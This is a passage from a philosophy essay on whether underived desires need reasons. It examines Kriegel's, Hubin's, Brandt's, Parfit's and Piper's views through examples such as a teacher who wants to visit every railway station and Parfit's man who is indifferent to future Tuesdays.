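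Kriegel's proposal also seems to give people reasons to do terrible things. Jean Kambanda wanted to incite the genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda, and on Kriegel's view this desire gave him some reason to do it. Kriegel replies that other reasons may have outweighed this one so completely that we can't tell it from no reason at all, or may have cancelled it. He borrows this distinction from John Pollock, who noticed that evidence can fail in two ways. If one witness tells you that a shop is open and two others tell you that it is shut, the first witness's testimony is outweighed, but it is still evidence. If you learn instead that she was describing another shop, her testimony is no longer evidence about this one.

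Cancellation fits Kambanda's case better, but it raises a question about the teacher. If facts about an end can cancel the reason that comes from wanting it, perhaps the fact that nothing counts in favour of the end can cancel it too. Kriegel's view would then have the same consequences as Restriction. To avoid this, he has to say that an evil end cancels the reason but a pointless one doesn't. He may be able to, since much counts against genocide and little counts against visiting stations. He describes his discussion as exploratory and admits that he has only limited confidence in the view.

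### Reasons against a desire

An agent can have no reason for a desire without having a reason against it, as is perhaps true of the liking for syrup. But there may also be good reasons against a desire that has none in its favour. If the patient has an operation and then feels like peeling off the scab, she may have no reason to want this, and the risk of infection is a good reason not to.

Hume thought that desires could be irrational only because of the beliefs that accompany them. Hubin illustrates this with a man who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, and another who is afraid to stand near a cliff because he thinks the edge will turn to whipped cream. Hubin notes that this criticism applies only to derived desires. It also requires the belief to be irrational, not merely false, so it doesn't apply to the patient who wants the mislabelled sugar pills.

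Hume argued that desires can't be irrational in themselves because they don't represent anything as true. Hubin rejects this argument but keeps much of its conclusion. A gambler who cares only about winning may know that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the last and still bet as though red were due. Neither his beliefs nor his desire is irrational, but his bet is, even though bets aren't true or false either. So something can be contrary to reason without representing anything. The example doesn't settle whether an underived desire can be contrary to reason.

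Richard Brandt proposed a test that also applies to underived desires. He thought a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after repeatedly and vividly imagining the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. For example, someone might stop wanting children after vividly imagining nappies and sleepless nights enough times. Hubin objects that people can lose a desire in this way for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. That would show that he is squeamish, but he still has a reason to order it if he wants it and isn't going to picture its origins. Hubin thinks what matters is whether the facts *should* make someone give up a desire, which Brandt's test doesn't establish.

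This objection seems right. If the teacher lost interest in stations after picturing four hundred wet platforms, we would still not know whether he had corrected a mistake or only bored himself. Brandt did offer people two reasons to prefer desires that pass his test: irrational desires tend to make them less happy and cause a kind of inner dissonance. But he admitted that these reasons would not move anyone who didn't care about happiness or avoiding dissonance. Hubin points out that the criticism of a desire then depends on what else the person wants.

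The daughter could criticise the project on this basis without challenging Hubin. If her father also wants to see his grandchildren but spends every weekend on trains, he has a reason to get rid of his desire to visit stations. On Hubin's view, though, he still has some reason to go to the station as long as he has the desire.

### Can desires be incoherent?

A conflict between two desires isn't always a fault. The patient can rationally want to go to the dentist and also want not to, because going will be good for her teeth but unpleasant. If she could save only one of two drowning strangers, it would be odd if she *didn't* want to save both. Beliefs and intentions are different. Someone who believes that the shop is open and also that it is shut has made a mistake, and someone who intends both to go and to stay at home has to change her plans.

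Some combinations of preferences seem irrational whatever the preferences are for. Suppose the patient prefers tablets to injections, injections to physiotherapy, and physiotherapy to tablets. If she would pay a pound each time to swap her treatment for one she prefers, she could spend three pounds and end up with the treatment she started with. Philosophers call this kind of clash *structural* irrationality. We can recognise it without knowing anything about her circumstances or agreeing on which treatment is best.

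Failing to want the means to one's ends seems to be another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports that some philosophers regard instrumental rationality, or adopting suitable means to one's ends, as the whole of practical rationality. Applied to desires, the requirement is a version of the norm that Smith illustrated with the man who wants a Picasso:

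- Rationality requires that: if you want E for its own sake, and believe that M is a means to E, then you want M.

The requirement covers the whole conditional, so an agent can meet it in more than one way. If the teacher wants to visit the station and sees that he must get up at five, he can meet it by wanting to get up at five or by ceasing to want to visit the station. The requirement therefore doesn't imply that he has a reason to get up. Someone who accepts Restriction could still explain why there seems to be something wrong with a man who longs to visit the station and is indifferent to the only train, by saying that he is incoherent even though he may have no reason to catch it.

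One objection to the requirement starts from Smith and Sinhababu's view that wanting a means is nothing over and above wanting the end and having the relevant belief. If so, a person who has the end and the belief could hardly fail to want the means, except by failing to put the two together. But derived desires seem able to outlast the beliefs behind them. Suppose the patient hears that the pharmacy on the corner has stopped selling her medicine. If she doesn't connect this with her plans for the afternoon, she may go on wanting to call at the pharmacy, and she may drop the desire as soon as someone reminds her why she had it. She no longer has the belief but still has the desire, so the desire can't just consist in that belief and a desire for health.

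Another worry is that the requirement demands too much. The teacher could reach his station by stealing a helicopter, but nobody would call him irrational for having no desire to steal one. In a starker example from John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood, a hungry person wants to be rid of her hunger, and killing herself would get rid of it, but rationality surely doesn't require her to want to kill herself. One answer is that the requirement applies only when a person attends to the fact that something is a means to what she wants, and most people never think of these means. If she does, the required desire may be extremely weak, and other desires will overwhelm it. Also, hungry people usually want to be rid of hunger only because they want to eat or feel comfortable, and killing themselves would achieve neither.

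It is still rather hard to believe that a person who notices that suicide would end her hunger must have even a slight desire for suicide. Someone who rejects this could limit the requirement to means the person has no decisive objection to. With that limit, the teacher would still be at fault if he wanted to visit the station and had no interest at all in the train.

Other structural requirements connect what people want with what they believe about reasons and with what they intend. The following four are plausible, at least with some qualifications:

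- If you believe that you have a reason to do something, you want to do it.
- If you believe that you ought to do something, you want to do it more than any available alternative.
- If you most want to do something and believe that you can, you intend to do it.
- If you most want to do something, believe that you can, and believe that it rules out something else, you do not intend the other thing.

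None of these requirements makes a desire irrational just because there is no reason for it. The teacher could meet all four by catching his train. But the first has a stronger version, on which people should want to do something *only* if they believe that they have a reason to do it. Suppose the teacher accepts Restriction, knows that there is no reason for his end, and concludes that he has no reason to visit the station. If he still wants to visit it, he is irrational by the stronger version. If the stronger version, Restriction and the thesis are all true, then every agent that fully understood its own reasons would be irrational in this way.

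That would be a very surprising result, and it gives defenders of the thesis a motive to follow Hubin. If wanting to visit the station gives the teacher a reason to visit it, he can believe that he has a reason to do what he wants, so he isn't incoherent. Defenders could instead reject the stronger version of the requirement, since Chang's urge to turn a cartwheel doesn't look irrational even in someone who sees no reason to turn one.

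### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In 1984 Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone would. But on Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, and he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays that might explain this. Hubin quotes Parfit's verdict: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

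The man's attitude doesn't rest on a false belief, and he breaks none of the requirements above. On Monday he can rank all his options consistently, want the means to his ends, and intend what he most wants. If he is irrational, it must be because of *what* he cares about. Hubin notices that Parfit is now criticising a pattern of concern, and in particular a gap in it, rather than a single desire. So the example doesn't immediately show that anything is wrong with the teacher, who has an odd extra desire rather than a missing one.

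Hubin also questions the charge that the pattern is arbitrary. A fact can be arbitrary from one point of view but not from another. The fact that a pain is mine and not yours, for example, may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but it isn't from the point of view of self-interest. To show that the man is irrational, Parfit would need to show that the man's attitude to Tuesdays is arbitrary from a point of view that rationality requires everyone to take. Hubin adds that we should not demand a reason from the man until we can give one for our own concern about pain on every day of the week. Hubin thinks we can't, because nobody has reasons for underived desires.

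Value-based philosophers will answer that what pain is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and that the man ignores this reason for one day of the week. Anyone who accepts Parfit's later argument from agony will find this convincing. But this answer assumes that facts about pain are reasons, so it can't independently support that claim.

Sharon Street has defended Future Tuesday Indifference against Parfit. But if the man is calm about the coming agony at 11.59 on Monday night and desperate to escape it two minutes later, he seems less like one person with unusual values than like two people taking turns in one body. He would be more consistent if he also didn't mind painful sensations *on* Tuesdays. He could then rightly be calm about Tuesday, because on Parfit's own account a sensation that a person doesn't dislike isn't bad for him. The man who looks clearly irrational is the one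 who knows he will hate the agony when it comes. Desire-based philosophers who count future desires, as Fehige does, can criticise this man too, since on their view he already has a reason on Monday to spare himself what he will desperately want to stop on Tuesday.

Parfit made a more general claim that would apply to the teacher, that it is irrational to want something "in no respect worth desiring". Hubin calls this a bald assertion. He accepts that things can be desirable by some standard, such as a moral or aesthetic one. But for almost any set of desires, he says, we can invent one standard that endorses it and another that doesn't, so a critic has to show that rationality requires people to meet her chosen standard. Richard Norman tried to do without such a standard by calling the desire for Anscombe's saucer of mud unintelligible, and therefore irrational. Hubin replies that someone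 whose desire baffles us might still have a reason to get some mud.

Parfit's argument does suggest a more modest criticism. Suppose the teacher's knee is as bad as the patient's, and he would rather endure severe pain than miss a station. If he has a reason to want to avoid the pain and none to want to visit the station, he is letting something that doesn't matter outweigh something that does. On a value-based view he is open to criticism for giving his desire that priority, but he could keep the desire and act on it when his knee is better.

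### Does an unsupported end make a life arbitrary?

The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks that people could not wholeheartedly commit to ends they regarded as unjustified. Her argument, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, starts from Harry Frankfurt's view that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, and judge themselves by these. The teacher, for example, might want to be rid of his wish to visit stations. But it is unclear why this second-order desire should settle the matter, since he could also ask whether he wants to have that desire, and so on through higher and higher orders.

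Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series without being arbitrary, by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. In doing so she decides that no further question remains. Piper objects in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that a person can't decide this. A bookkeeper doesn't make her sums correct by resolving not to check them again. Piper thinks the commitment was arbitrary if there were no good grounds for stopping.

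Piper calls the view that desires alone provide our final ends the Humean conception of the self. She argues that if it were true, any end would look arbitrary once we reflected on it, and we couldn't commit ourselves to any action without reservation, a condition she calls moral paralysis. Since she isn't paralysed, she concludes that this conception doesn't describe people accurately. She mentions that Charles Taylor seems to accept that an authentic person will never stop re-evaluating her choices or doubting the result.

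This argument assumes that people can't commit themselves to an end unless they think it is justified. If they can, the Humean conception doesn't predict paralysis, so the absence of paralysis is no evidence against it. Piper could reply that people avoid paralysis only because they take their ends to be justified, and would waver if they came to believe otherwise. Some people probably would. A woman who had given her life to a political cause might well be shaken if she became convinced that nothing could be said for it. But the teacher still sets his alarm to visit the stations, though he has known from the beginning that there is no point in visiting them all.

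Frankfurt also held that love we cannot help needs no justification. A father doesn't usually love his daughter because he has concluded that he has reason to, and he would find it odd to be asked to defend his love. He never chose to love her over the alternatives, so his love isn't arbitrary the way choosing a lottery number is. Such love explains better than decisiveness does why ordinary people aren't paralysed. They can't abandon what they love whenever they have a doubt, and their love gives them plenty to do.

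But being unable to help loving something doesn't show that it is worth loving. A woman may be unable to stop loving a man who mistreats her, and she may reasonably wonder whether she should try. Frankfurt could say that she doesn't identify with her love, because she wants to be free of it. Piper would then ask what gives the wish to be free its authority, and the series of higher-order desires would start again. Frankfurt's claim is most convincing for people who are content with what they love, who are also the least likely to ask for a justification.

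Piper's own solution would be a set of criteria for identifying rational final ends. Gary Watson proposed that reason supplies values that define a "good, fulfilling, and defensible life", and that these values stop the regress. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Piper answers that calling such ends defensible doesn't make them so. She thinks proper criteria would have to give us conclusive reasons to have exactly the desires we should have.

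Piper's standard is much stricter than the opponents of the thesis need. They claim only that an agent could have some reason for each of its desires. By Piper's standard, the student who was drawn to philosophy but could have chosen medicine chooses arbitrarily, even though she has a reason for her choice. If a life is arbitrary whenever the person could equally well have had other ends, most lives would be arbitrary even if the thesis were false.
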